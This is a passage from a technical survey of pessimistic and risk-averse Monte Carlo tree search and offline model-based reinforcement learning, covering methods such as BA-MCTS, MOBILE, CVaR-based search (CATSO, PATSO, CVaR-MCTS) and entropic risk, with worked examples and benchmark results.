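Here m(a) and σ(a) are the mean and standard deviation of move a, and w(a) is its share of the visits. If a move can lead to several positions, the program averages their means and standard deviations, weighted by visits, then multiplies both averages by the discount factor and adds the average reward to the mean.

The exponent p controls how much the better moves count. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary average, while higher values move the result towards the maximum (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022, *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*). For two equally visited moves worth 0.90 and 0.50, the result is 0.70 at p = 1, 0.73 at p = 2 and 0.89 at p = 100.

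Dam, Stenger and colleagues offer two selection rules. The optimistic rule picks the move with the highest m + C · σ · √(log N), where C is a constant. The other, Thompson sampling, draws a random value from each move's distribution and follows the move with the highest draw, so uncertain moves get some visits without a fixed bonus. In the 2025 version of the paper, they prove that the method converges to the optimal policy, with an error proportional to 1/√n after n simulations.

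The method did well in five small tasks with random events. In SixArms, where an agent chooses among six risky routes with different rewards, it was the only method to get good results. In Taxi, where an agent collects passengers on a grid and sometimes slips sideways, only the version with Thompson sampling picked up all three passengers.

In a larger test, a version of Pac-Man where the player sees only nearby squares, Thompson sampling scored an average of 77.7 with 65,536 simulations. An earlier Bayesian method called D2NG scored 72.2, and UCT, the standard search, scored 28.5. With 1,024 simulations, D2NG scored higher than Thompson sampling, 71.6 to 67.4. Thompson sampling's gain over UCT is therefore large, but its gain over D2NG is small and depends on the number of simulations.

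These standard deviations carry little information about the evaluator. In the experiments, the starting standard deviation was 30 for every position, and the uncertainty shrinks to zero as visits accumulate. It therefore mostly represents search uncertainty in a random environment.

Dam and colleagues don't run the method pessimistically. Neither selection rule penalizes uncertainty, and every exponent they tried was at least 1, so the backup was never lower than the average. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean would not give a sensible lower bound at the exponents they often found best, such as 100. Suppose one move is worth 0.90 ± 0.02 and another 0.50 ± 0.30, with equal visits. At p = 100, the position gets a mean of 0.89, almost entirely from the first move, and a standard deviation of 0.30, almost entirely from the second. The subtraction gives 0.60, although the program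 could play the first move, whose lower bound is 0.88.

A negative exponent would lower the mean, but only by moving it towards the value of the worst move, which the program is free to avoid. It would also move the standard deviation towards the smallest among the moves, which would reduce the penalty for uncertainty.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) describes a different algorithm, also abbreviated W-MCTS, that is pessimistic. It allows for errors in its learned model of the environment by considering all models within a certain Wasserstein distance of the learned one, and it reduces that distance as it visits a position more often. The search in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) backs up the worst expected value over a set of possible transitions and rewards. It estimates leaf values with a simple rollout,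 so its worst case covers errors about how the environment behaves but not errors in those estimates.

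## Pessimistic planning from a fixed dataset

A program that learns from a fixed dataset can't correct its model of the environment by trying things out. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to whole plans, because a search for the highest predicted return favors plans whose returns the model overestimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism also loses its main benefit, because the program can't collect new data about uncertain actions. Offline learning is the cleanest test of pessimism, since a penalty can't change what data the program collects.

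### How Bayes Adaptive MCTS works

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) combines tree search with a penalty in this setting. Its method, BA-MCTS, first trains an ensemble of models on the dataset, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. The models start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and may disagree elsewhere.

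The program also keeps a belief, which is a probability for each member. With K members, each starts at 1/K. After a transition from state s through action a to state s′ with reward r, the program updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(i) ∝ b(i) · Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) · Rᵢ(r | s, a)

Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the likelihoods that member i gave to the next state and the reward. If three members start with a belief of one third each and the products of their likelihoods are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the belief moves to those values. Treating the belief as part of the state turns the problem into a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which a plan can allow for what the program will learn. Adding the penalty makes it a pessimistic Bayes-adaptive decision process.

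Before a search, the program updates its belief about which model in the ensemble is right, using real evidence from the recorded trajectory that led to the starting state. During the search, the models generate the transitions, so these aren't evidence of which one is right. Updating on them only keeps each imagined future consistent, by giving models that predicted the early steps well more weight in the later ones.

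The benchmark tasks have continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so the search can't list every action. Instead, it uses progressive widening. At a position with N visits, it adds a new action from the current policy only if N^α, rounded down, is at least the number of actions already there. Otherwise it chooses among the existing actions by average value plus an exploration bonus. With α = 0.5, a search of 50 simulations tries eight actions at the root.

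A similar rule limits the number of next states for each action. Chen and colleagues allowed only one next state per action in nine of the twelve tasks in their ablation study. In those tasks, the search never compared two members' predictions for the same action, and their disagreement affected the search only through the penalty.

The backup takes the ordinary mean of pessimistic rewards. In the ablation study, the program searched from 10% of the states it imagined during training, with 50 simulations each, and used the results to train a policy network. That network then acted without search. The experiments therefore test whether pessimistic search trains a better policy, not whether it picks better moves during play.

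### The reward penalty

BA-MCTS replaces each reward r with

r̃ = r − λ · (standard deviation over members i of [ rᵢ + γ · Q(s′ᵢ, a′) ])

Here rᵢ and s′ᵢ are member i's predictions of the reward and the next state, Q is a learned value network that all members share, a′ is the policy's next action, γ is the discount factor, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The quantity in square brackets is a one-step lookahead target.

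Suppose γ is 0.9, λ is 0.5, and three members assess an unfamiliar action as follows.

| | Predicted reward | Value of predicted next state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Member 2 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Member 3 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The targets for the unfamiliar action have a mean of 7.9 and a standard deviation of 2.49, so the penalty is 1.25 and a reward of 1.0 becomes −0.25. For a familiar action, the three targets might be 7.8, 8.0 and 7.6, with a mean of 7.8 and a penalty of 0.08. The unfamiliar action has a slightly higher mean, but after the penalty the familiar action scores higher, at 7.72 compared with 6.65.

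*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Sun et al., 2023) introduced this form of penalty in a method called MOBILE. Earlier methods penalized disagreement about the next state, even when the difference had no effect on the outcome. Sun et al. found that disagreement about the target can be much closer to the true error in the one-step value. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such penalties are noisy because programs usually estimate them from a few random samples.

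The penalty formula weights every member equally, regardless of the belief in each. If real observations had raised the belief in member 1 to 98%, the expected target would be about 9.9, but the penalty would still be 1.25. Learning which model is right therefore improves the forecast but doesn't make the program less pessimistic about that action.

Chen and colleagues prove that, after E simulations, the search's value for the root differs from the best achievable value in the penalized model by at most

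C₀ · E^(−γ₀) + γ^d · ε

Here d is the maximum search depth, ε is the largest error of the value network at a leaf, and C₀ and γ₀ are constants. The recursions in the proof give γ₀ = 1/(10d), which makes the guarantee very weak in practice. Even at a depth of two, halving the first term takes about a million times as many simulations. The theorem also covers only the penalized model. Whether good plans in that model are good in reality depends on the penalties being large enough, as in the theorem of Jin and colleagues.

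### Regions where no model is right

Chen and colleagues point out that all the members learned from the same data, so there may be regions where none of them generalizes well. The belief can't show this, because the update only compares members with each other. If they assign likelihoods of 0.000006, 0.000003 and 0.000001 to an observed transition, the belief is again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as if the first member had predicted the transition well.

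Consistent with this, updating the belief reduced the overall error in imagined futures on 10 of 12 datasets. The error fell from 201.5 to 37.6 on one of these datasets but only from 119.1 to 88.8 on another, since choosing the best member helps much less when all the members predict poorly.

The penalty can cover these regions only where the members disagree. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tests how well disagreement tracks error when a policy has learned to exploit the model. The researchers trained policies without a penalty, took the five whose predicted returns were most inflated, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and true error was 0.61, compared with 0.82 on recorded data that the models had not trained on. On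 Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 0.79 on both. Disagreement is therefore a useful signal of error, but optimizing against the model can lead a program to regions where it is less reliable.

### Benchmark results

The main benchmark, D4RL, has twelve datasets for the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The datasets range from random behavior to a mixture that includes expert behavior. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

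BA-MCTS averaged 80.3 over three training runs. MOBILE averaged 76.5, and Lu and colleagues' program, which uses a penalty but neither a belief nor search, averaged 65.2. The lead over MOBILE is doubtful, because the 76.5 comes from Chen and colleagues' own runs, while *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists MOBILE at 80.0. More than half of the difference between the two MOBILE averages comes from a single dataset, Hopper with random data, where MOBILE scored 8.0 in Chen and colleagues' runs and 31.9 in the 2025 paper. The same paper lists four newer methods with averages between 80.9 and 83.6.

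Chen and colleagues also tested BA-MCTS on three tasks in controlling a tokamak, a type of nuclear fusion reactor, using a simulator trained on data from a real reactor. The score is minus the tracking error, so closer to zero is better. BA-MCTS averaged −20.6, the version without search −28.0 and Lu and colleagues' program −71.0. These tasks involve a lot of randomness, but Chen and colleagues did no runs without the penalty.

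### How much the penalty contributes

For the ablation study, Chen and colleagues started from Lu and colleagues' program and added one part at a time. They then set λ to zero in each of their own versions. The table shows average D4RL scores.

| Version | With penalty | Without penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' program | 65.2 | not tested | unknown |
| Belief updating added | 71.1 | 55.4 | 15.6 |
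| Belief updating and search added | 74.5 | 60.6 | 13.9 |
| As above, with a policy that imitates the search | 74.6 | 68.0 | 6.6 |

With the penalty, belief updating added 5.9 points and search added another 3.4. Removing the penalty from the full method lowered performance by 13.9 points, so pessimism had the largest measured effect. *MOPO* (2020), an early study of reward penalties, likewise found that programs with a penalty did significantly better than those without.

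Search added 5.1 points even without the penalty, so on average it didn't worsen the exploitation of model errors. But nearly all of this gain came from one Walker2d dataset, where the version without search scored 53.4 with a standard deviation of 38.0.

The study doesn't fully separate the three effects. It includes no penalty-free run of Lu and colleagues' program, so it doesn't show what belief updating adds without pessimism. It also includes no version with search but no belief updating. For a fair comparison with Lu and colleagues' program, the ablation used that program's penalty instead of the formula above, so it doesn't measure the effect of the penalty in BA-MCTS's main results.

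The penalty's effect also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the HalfCheetah dataset that includes expert data, removing the penalty cut the full method's score from 76.2 to 26.6. On four of the twelve datasets, the method scored higher without the penalty, though mostly by small margins. The best value of λ depends on the task. Chen and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 100, mostly taken from Lu and colleagues' tuning.

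### Penalizing the reward or the value

Subtracting a margin from the reward gives the same number as subtracting it from the backed-up value in that step, since (r − margin) + γV = (r + γV) − margin. In practice, though, a reward penalty usually measures disagreement between models of the environment, while a value penalty can measure disagreement between value networks. In BA-MCTS, all models in the ensemble share one value network, so if they predict the same next state and reward, the penalty is zero even if the estimated value of that state is badly wrong.

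Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exposed this gap by replacing the learned models with the real simulator, which made predictions perfect and reduced every model-based penalty to zero. MOBILE's score then fell from 106.6 to 17.2 on one Hopper dataset and from 115.2 to 7.7 on one Walker2d dataset. If model errors had been the only problem, scores should have held up or improved.

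The problem arose because these programs, to limit model errors, simulate only short sequences of steps from recorded states. Some states can come up only at the last step of a sequence. The program uses their values to train those of earlier states but never trains the values of the last states. If the value network overestimates one of these values, nothing corrects the error, and the policy learns to move toward that state. These states usually lie far from the data, where the predictions of learned models also differ, so the reward penalty had been accidentally hiding the problem. In a small test environment, correcting the values of 0.4% of states solved the problem.

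Sims and colleagues' own method trains several value networks and backs up the lowest of their values:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · min over j of Qⱼ(s′, a′)

With the real simulator, it scored 101.6 and 103.5 on the same two datasets. This is closer to a penalty for evaluator uncertainty, and the lesson probably applies to tree search, which also stops at a leaf and relies on a value network for everything beyond it. A reward penalty covers the steps to the leaf but doesn't directly cover an error in the leaf's score. Sims and colleagues note that models for D4RL are unusually accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. They also note that a program can use both penalties.

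Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, build pessimism into the average instead of subtracting a margin. For each action, their program keeps the k models that predict the lowest next values and weights each in proportion to exp(−value / λ), so the lowest value gets the most weight. Here λ controls how evenly the weight is spread. In the three-member example, the next values are 10, 9 and 4. With k = 2 and λ = 5, the weights on 9 and 4 are 0.27 and 0.73, so the program backs up 5.3 instead of the plain average of 7.7. Lin and colleagues prove that the result is a lower bound on the true return if the ensemble contains the true model. That condition fails in the regions Chen and colleagues worry about, where every member is wrong.

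### Planning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues question whether offline planning needs pessimism. Their program trains 100 models and maximizes its average return over them, with no penalty and no tree search. It uses the history of the current episode to adapt its actions. On the twelve D4RL datasets it averaged 80.1, about the same as BA-MCTS. Adding weak penalties left the average almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, while stronger ones reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4.

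The length of the imagined sequences may explain the contrast with BA-MCTS, which lost 13.9 points without its penalty. Ni and colleagues' sequences often ran for hundreds of steps, stopping only when the models disagreed more than they did anywhere in the dataset. When a stricter limit shortened the sequences, the average fell to 22.5 and the program greatly overestimated its values, much as in Sims and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues used sequences of 5 to 47 steps and settings tuned for use with a penalty. Removing the penalty may therefore have exposed a problem that longer sequences would have reduced. If so, the ablation overstates how much a program designed without a penalty would lose. Nobody appears to have tested BA-MCTS with longer sequences and no penalty.

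Ni and colleagues also describe a choice where pessimism fails. One slot machine is known to pay 1 unit on half of its plays, and the data contain nothing about a second machine. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, a program never tries the second machine. Suppose it has 100 plays and the second machine pays 90% of the time. The pessimistic program earns about 50, while one that tries the second machine ten times and then keeps the better one earns about 90. If the second machine pays only 10% of the time, the program that tries it earns about 46 instead of 50. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that a program should explore when the expected benefit of resolving the uncertainty exceeds the expected loss from exploring.

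Exploring works only if enough time is left to use what it reveals, as with the learner that Sentenac and colleagues studied. Pessimism remained valuable on some datasets. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised Ni and colleagues' score from 54.2 to 105.8, and their method was among the best on only 3 of 15 datasets with decent but narrow data. The two approaches can also be combined. Jeong and colleagues started from conservatively trained policies and consistently improved them with adaptive planning.

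### MuZero-type agents

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of the environment and searches inside it. When MuZero learns from a fixed dataset, the model's errors can build up as the search gets deeper. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaces the deep search with a single step of lookahead, which limits how far errors can compound but gives up what a deeper search might find.

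Search can still help during play. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) trained agents on a fixed set of recorded StarCraft II games. Training the policy and its value estimate together could be unstable, so one agent learned to imitate the recorded players and used tree search only when playing. This was stable and produced better policies. The search considered only moves sampled from the imitation policy, which probably kept it close to the recorded play without an explicit penalty.

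Chen and colleagues compared BA-MCTS with Sampled EfficientZero, a MuZero-type agent, on the D4RL datasets. Sampled EfficientZero did far worse and usually took longer to train. It has no ensemble and doesn't explicitly account for model uncertainty, but it also learns its model and policy together instead of in separate stages, so the result doesn't show how much a penalty would have helped. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a MuZero-type agent offline both with and without a penalty for uncertainty.

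## Penalizing bad outcomes: quantiles, tail averages and distributional search

The penalties described so far lower a value because the estimate may be wrong. A program can also lower a value because the move may turn out badly, even when the odds are known exactly. Suppose one move always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, so a mean backup gives them the same value, but a player who must avoid a 0 will prefer the first move. A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into a single number that reflects such a preference.

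### Four risk measures

For a random return X, the four most common measures are:

- **Variance penalty:** E[X] − λ · Var(X), the mean minus a weight λ times the variance.
- **Quantile:** the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least τ. In finance this is the value at risk.
- **Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR):** the average of the worst fraction τ of outcomes, or (1/τ) times the integral of the quantiles from 0 to τ.
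- **Entropic risk:** −(1/β) · ln E[exp(−βX)]. As β approaches 0 this approaches the mean, and as β grows it approaches the worst outcome.

To compute CVaR from a list of outcomes, a program sorts them and takes the worst ones until their total probability reaches τ, counting only part of the last one if necessary. It then adds up these outcomes, weighted by the probability counted for each, and divides by τ. For the even chance of 10 or 0 with τ = 0.75, the result is (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.75 ≈ 3.33.

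| Measure | Sure 5 | Even chance of 10 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.25 | 5 | −1.25 |
| Quantile, τ = 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.25 | 5 | 0 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.1 | 5 | 3.80 |

All four measures favor the sure 5, but the variance penalty has a serious flaw. It gives the gamble −1.25, so a program using it would choose a sure 0 over the gamble, even though the gamble never pays less than 0 and pays 10 half the time. The chance of winning 10 increases the variance, so the penalty counts it as a risk. A penalty on the standard deviation has the same flaw here if its weight is above 1.

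Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains this as a failure of monotonicity, the rule that an option at least as good as another in every case should never rank below it. Monotonicity is one of the four conditions that define a coherent risk measure. The others concern adding a fixed amount to every outcome, rescaling all outcomes, and combining two risks, which should never be worse than bearing them separately.

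Quantiles fail the last condition, and they don't measure how bad the worst outcomes are. For example, suppose two gambles each pay 10 with probability 0.95, but otherwise the first pays 0 and the second loses 1,000. At τ = 0.1, both have a quantile of 10, but their CVaRs are 5 and −495. CVaR meets all four conditions, which is one reason most recent work on risk in planning uses it.

### Whole-return and nested CVaR

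When a program makes several decisions in a row, it can apply CVaR to the total return or at every step, and this choice can change which move it picks. Suppose a fair coin pays 20 for heads and ends the game. Tails pays nothing, but the program then chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal probability. Let τ be 0.5.

| Choice after tails | CVaR of the whole return, from the start | CVaR after tails | Nested CVaR, from the start |
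|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 or 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the worst half of all outcomes is exactly the cases where the coin lands tails. The whole-return CVaR is therefore the average return after tails, and the gamble's average of 6 beats the sure 5. But if the program gets tails and computes the CVaR again with τ = 0.5, the gamble is worth 0 and the program switches to the sure 5. To stick to its original plan, it would have to keep track of the fact that tails already put it in the worst half, and maximize the plain average from there.

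Nested CVaR avoids this inconsistency. It works backwards from the end, replacing each random step with the average of the worst fraction τ of the values that follow. The program plans from the start to take the sure 5 after tails, and it still takes it when tails comes up. Working backwards suits tree search, which also computes the value of a position from the values below it.

The drawback is that nested CVaR assumes bad luck at every step. If a program flips ten fair coins and scores 1 for each head, its average total in the worst half of games is 3.77. The nested value at τ = 0.5 is 0, because it assumes every coin lands tails, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. Rigter notes that this compounding can make nested measures much more conservative and harder to interpret.

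It also makes them harder to estimate. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, add nested CVaR to three planning algorithms for problems where the program can't observe the full state. They chose it because the equations for whole-return CVaR are hard to solve in practice. In benchmark tests, their planners had lower tail risk than the versions that maximize the average. But their bound on how far a search can underestimate the nested cost contains the factor

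d + (d − 1)/τ + (d − 2)/τ² + … + 1/τᵈ⁻¹

where d is the number of steps left. With five steps, this is 15 for the ordinary average (τ = 1) and 12,345 for τ = 0.1. The bound may be far from tight, but it suggests that deep searches with a small τ need very large samples.

Entropic risk lets a program evaluate the whole return while still working backwards one step at a time. Since exp(−β(a + b)) = exp(−βa) · exp(−βb), a reward already received multiplies the exponential term for every remaining option by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) describes entropic risk, which includes the mean as a limiting case, as the only risk measure that decomposes in this way. With a discount factor γ, the risk parameter at depth h becomes β · γʰ, so the program penalizes risks further ahead less heavily.

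Santos and colleagues replace the averages in the tree with entropic estimates and prove that the result converges to the optimal value. For a single decision with costs between −R and R, their bound on the error after n samples is proportional to exp(2βR) / √n. With R = 1, raising β from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by 7.4, so keeping the same bound requires about 55 times as many samples.

In *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021) also judge the whole return. Their program adds the rewards so far to the simulated future rewards before applying a utility function, which can give losses more weight than gains. To explore, it uses a distribution for each move that represents uncertainty about the move's average utility. It then plays the move with the highest average utility. In an investment problem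 with a strongly risk-averse utility function, the program learned after about 400 episodes never to invest, which was the optimal policy. Q-learning, a standard method based on average returns, didn't settle on a stable policy.

### How CATSO and PATSO work

The program has to store a distribution of returns because CVaR can't be computed from an average alone. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two distributional forms of MCTS for nested CVaR: Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism (CATSO) and Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism (PATSO). Both store a distribution of returns for each move but only a single value for each position.

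When a simulation takes a move, the program records the immediate reward plus the discounted current value of the position that follows. CATSO adds 1 to the count of the nearest value on a fixed grid. PATSO stores each observed value with a weight. To save memory, it can limit the number of stored values by merging the two closest into their weighted average.

These stored distributions can have any shape, unlike the normal distributions in the Wasserstein MCTS of Dam and colleagues. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the even chance of 10 or 0 has a CVaR of −1.36 at τ = 0.25, which is below the worst possible outcome of 0.

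To select a move, the program uses Thompson sampling. It draws random weights for each move's stored values, computes the CVaR with these weights, and follows the move with the largest value of

sampled CVaR + C · N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s, a)

The second term is an exploration bonus, and C is a constant that sets its size.

The backup gives each position the average of its moves' CVaRs, weighted by visits:

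V(s) = Σ ( N(s, a) / N(s) ) · CVaR(s, a)

Suppose a position offers the sure 5, visited 30 times, and the even chance of 10 or 0, visited ten times with five of each result. CATSO and PATSO apply CVaR to each move separately. At τ = 0.25, the CVaRs are 5 and 0, and the position's value is their visit-weighted average, 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75. This value approaches 5 as more visits go to the sure 5. Pooling all 40 returns and averaging the worst ten would give 2.5, but that treats the program's own choice between moves as chance. When the search ends, both algorithms play the move with the highest CVaR.

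The two algorithms treat rarely visited moves differently. CATSO starts the count for every grid value, including the worst, at 1. With a grid of 101 values and τ = 0.05, a move that has always returned the middle value needs about 900 visits before the worst 5% of its stored distribution includes any actual returns. CATSO's stored CVaR is therefore pessimistic about moves with few visits as well as about risky ones.

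PATSO starts with an empty list, so it can't account for a disaster that hasn't yet occurred in the search. If a move has a 2% chance of disaster on each visit, there is a 36% chance that 50 visits won't include one.

### The error bound

Trinh and colleagues prove that after n simulations, the expected difference between the root's estimated value and its true nested CVaR is at most C′ / √n, where C′ is a constant. Halving this bound therefore takes four times as many simulations. The theorem has several conditions:

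- The tree has a fixed depth, rewards are bounded, and each move can lead to only finitely many positions.
- At every position, one move has a higher CVaR than all the others.
- The rollouts that evaluate the leaves converge to the correct leaf values at the same rate.
- CATSO's grid stays fixed and PATSO's list has no limit.

The bound is relative to the best answer that CATSO's grid can represent. Relative to the true distribution, CATSO has an additional error proportional to the grid spacing divided by τ, and merging values in PATSO adds a similar error. This error grows as τ shrinks because CVaR then depends on a smaller part of the distribution. For example, if 5% of the stored values are each wrong by 1 in the same direction, the mean moves by 0.05, but the CVaR at τ = 0.05 can move by 1.

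Random rollouts in an exact simulator can meet the condition on leaf values, but a value network that returns the same wrong number on every visit violates it, and the search then converges to a value that includes the error. Trinh and colleagues analyze only small problems with known rules and leave learned dynamics and neural value estimates to future work.

### Results on five benchmarks

Trinh and colleagues tested their algorithms on five tasks in which the best average and the best CVaR call for different moves:

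- **Two-Level Risky Treasure:** the program can take a safe reward of 2 or a risky route that pays 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10.
- **Autonomous Vehicle:** a car crosses a network of roads whose costs vary by road type.
- **Risky Shortcut:** a short route passes a cliff, with a 2% chance that wind will push the program off course in a windy cell.
- **Betting Game:** the program bets a fraction of its money up to six times.
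- **Guarded Maze:** a short path passes a guard who may impose a large penalty.

Each algorithm ran 50 times, with 10,000 to 100,000 simulations depending on the task, and each run was tested in 200 games. The table compares the two algorithms with UCT, the standard search based on averages. It shows the average return in the worst fraction τ of test games, with the average number of disasters per 200 games in brackets. Each task has its own scale.

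| Task | τ | UCT | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Level Risky Treasure | 0.25 | −10.0 (119.8) | 2.0 (0) | 2.0 (0) |
| Autonomous Vehicle | 0.05 | −31.7 (2.8) | −31.4 (3.4) | −28.2 (0) |
| Risky Shortcut | 0.05 | −14.6 (8.1) | 0.0 (0) | 0.0 (0) |
| Betting Game | 0.25 | −16.0 (21.1) | −5.6 (2.0) | −13.7 (8.5) |
| Guarded Maze | 0.25 | −0.132 (61.7) | −0.042 (1.3) | −0.039 (0) |

PATSO had better tail returns and fewer disasters than UCT on all five tasks, and CATSO did on four. Two other searches based on single values, MaxUCT and PowerUCT, did about as badly as UCT. The differences are large, but none of these three searches is designed to optimize CVaR. The results therefore show that a search for good tails finds them when they exist, but not that CATSO or PATSO is better than other risk-averse searches. The experiments used an adaptive grid for CATSO and a limited list for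 PATSO, so the 1/√n bound doesn't apply to them directly.

Risky Treasure shows how much average return can be lost by maximizing a tail average. By the listed payoffs, the risky route returns 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 10 = 194 on average, compared with 2 for the safe one. At τ = 0.25, the tail average excludes the prize of 500 because the worst quarter of the risky route's outcomes contains only losses. The safe route is right for a program that plays once and must not lose 10, but a program that plays hundreds of times should almost certainly take the risky one.

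The search optimizes nested CVaR, but the table reports test returns as the CVaR of the whole return. In Autonomous Vehicle, CATSO estimated the nested value much more accurately than PATSO (an error of 1.43 against 5.06), yet its test return was about the same as UCT's. In the Betting Game, PATSO had the more accurate estimate but CATSO had the better test return. These mismatches may arise partly because the two kinds of CVaR differ, and possibly also because an accurate value for the root doesn't guarantee the right move.

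The road costs may explain what happened in Autonomous Vehicle. A "lane" section always costs 4, while a "street" section costs 2, 3 or 5 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The table compares routes of seven sections, all of one type.

| Route | Average cost | Worst 5% of whole trips | Nested CVaR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven lanes | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Seven streets | 23.8 | 31.1 | 35 |

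PATSO's test cost of 28.2 is close to the figure for lanes, and the other two test costs, 31.4 and 31.7, are close to the whole-trip figure for streets. Both kinds of CVaR favor lanes here, so if CATSO mostly used streets, it probably chose the wrong route even by its own measure. The nested figure for streets overstates the danger, since a car would meet the highest cost on all seven sections only about once in 600 trips.

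### Limiting the tail of a cost

A program can maximize its average reward while keeping the tail of a separate cost below a limit, instead of maximizing a tail average. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* describes two algorithms that do this, CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS. In a driving task, the reward might be speed and the cost might be damage from crashes.

CVaR-MCTS follows the move with the largest value of

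Q(s, a) + b₁ · g(s, a) − λ · ( K(s, a) + b₂ · g(s, a) − B(s) )

- Q(s, a) is the average reward.
- K(s, a) is the estimated average cost in the worst fraction τ of simulations.
- B(s) is the part of the cost limit that remains at this position.
- g(s, a) = √( ln N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) ), which is large for moves with few visits.
- b₁ and b₂ are constants.
- λ is the price of risk. The program raises it when the estimated tail cost is above the remaining limit and lowers it otherwise.

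The rule is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs. The two terms that contain g(s, a) add up to (b₁ − λ · b₂) · g(s, a). If λ rises above b₁ / b₂, this sum penalizes moves with few visits, and the search may pass over safe moves that it hasn't explored enough.

W-MCTS uses the same rule, but allows for errors in its learned model by adding a margin of L · ε₀ / √N(s) to the estimated tail cost. The term ε₀ / √N(s) is the Wasserstein distance mentioned earlier, and L bounds how much the tail cost can change over that distance. If the estimate plus the margin is within the limit, the theorem guarantees that the true tail cost is also within it with probability at least 1 − 2/n² − 2 · exp(−2ε₀²), where n is the number of simulations. With many simulations, this lower bound is about 73% for ε₀ = 1 and 99.9% for ε₀ = 2.

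The guarantee for CVaR-MCTS depends on the number of visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the program limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. If the limit applies to the worst 10%, the paper's formula requires about 1,500 visits at every internal position to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the true average exceeds the limit by no more than 1. Reducing that excess to 0.1 requires about 148,000 visits at each position.

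Shrinking W-MCTS's margin with every visit makes sense if each visit is a new observation of the real environment. If the program searches inside a fixed learned model, further visits only add samples from that model, so the margin approaches zero while the model's errors remain.

Both algorithms did well in four simulated driving scenes. The table shows the results on the highway, averaged over 30 runs. Rewards and costs are on a scale from 0 to 1.

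| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MCTS | 0.414 | 0.573 | 0.695 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.763 | 0.221 | 0.298 |
| W-MCTS | 0.836 | 0.148 | 0.236 |

The results for the intersection, roundabout and racetrack were similar. The reduction in tail cost is large, but the difference in rewards is puzzling. A limit on cost can only rule out policies, so the best policy under the limit can't earn more than the best policy without it. Standard MCTS earned about half as much, so it must have been far from the best policy for its own objective. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better search in general rather than from controlling risk.

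### Chance and ignorance in one objective

A tail average can also account for uncertainty about the environment if the return distribution includes that uncertainty. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) starts with a prior distribution over possible models, so each simulated future depends both on which model is correct and on chance events within that model. A return can fall in the worst fraction τ because of an unfavorable model, bad luck or both.

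Their algorithm relies on another way of writing CVaR:

CVaR(X) = the minimum of E[ξ · X], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/τ and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ reweights the outcomes, as if an adversary could make any outcome up to 1/τ times as likely, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. With τ = 0.1, the adversary could make a bad model five times as likely and a bad run within that model twice as likely, since 5 × 2 = 10. In the earlier coin game, where τ = 0.5, it would use its whole allowance to double the probability of tails. It then couldn't change the gamble's odds, so the whole-return plan uses the plain average after tails.

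This turns the problem into a two-player game against the adversary. The search uses the ordinary mean backup, and the pessimism comes from the adversary's choices. The adversary can change probabilities by any amount within its allowance, so the search adds options for it gradually, using a statistical model to estimate which would do the most harm.

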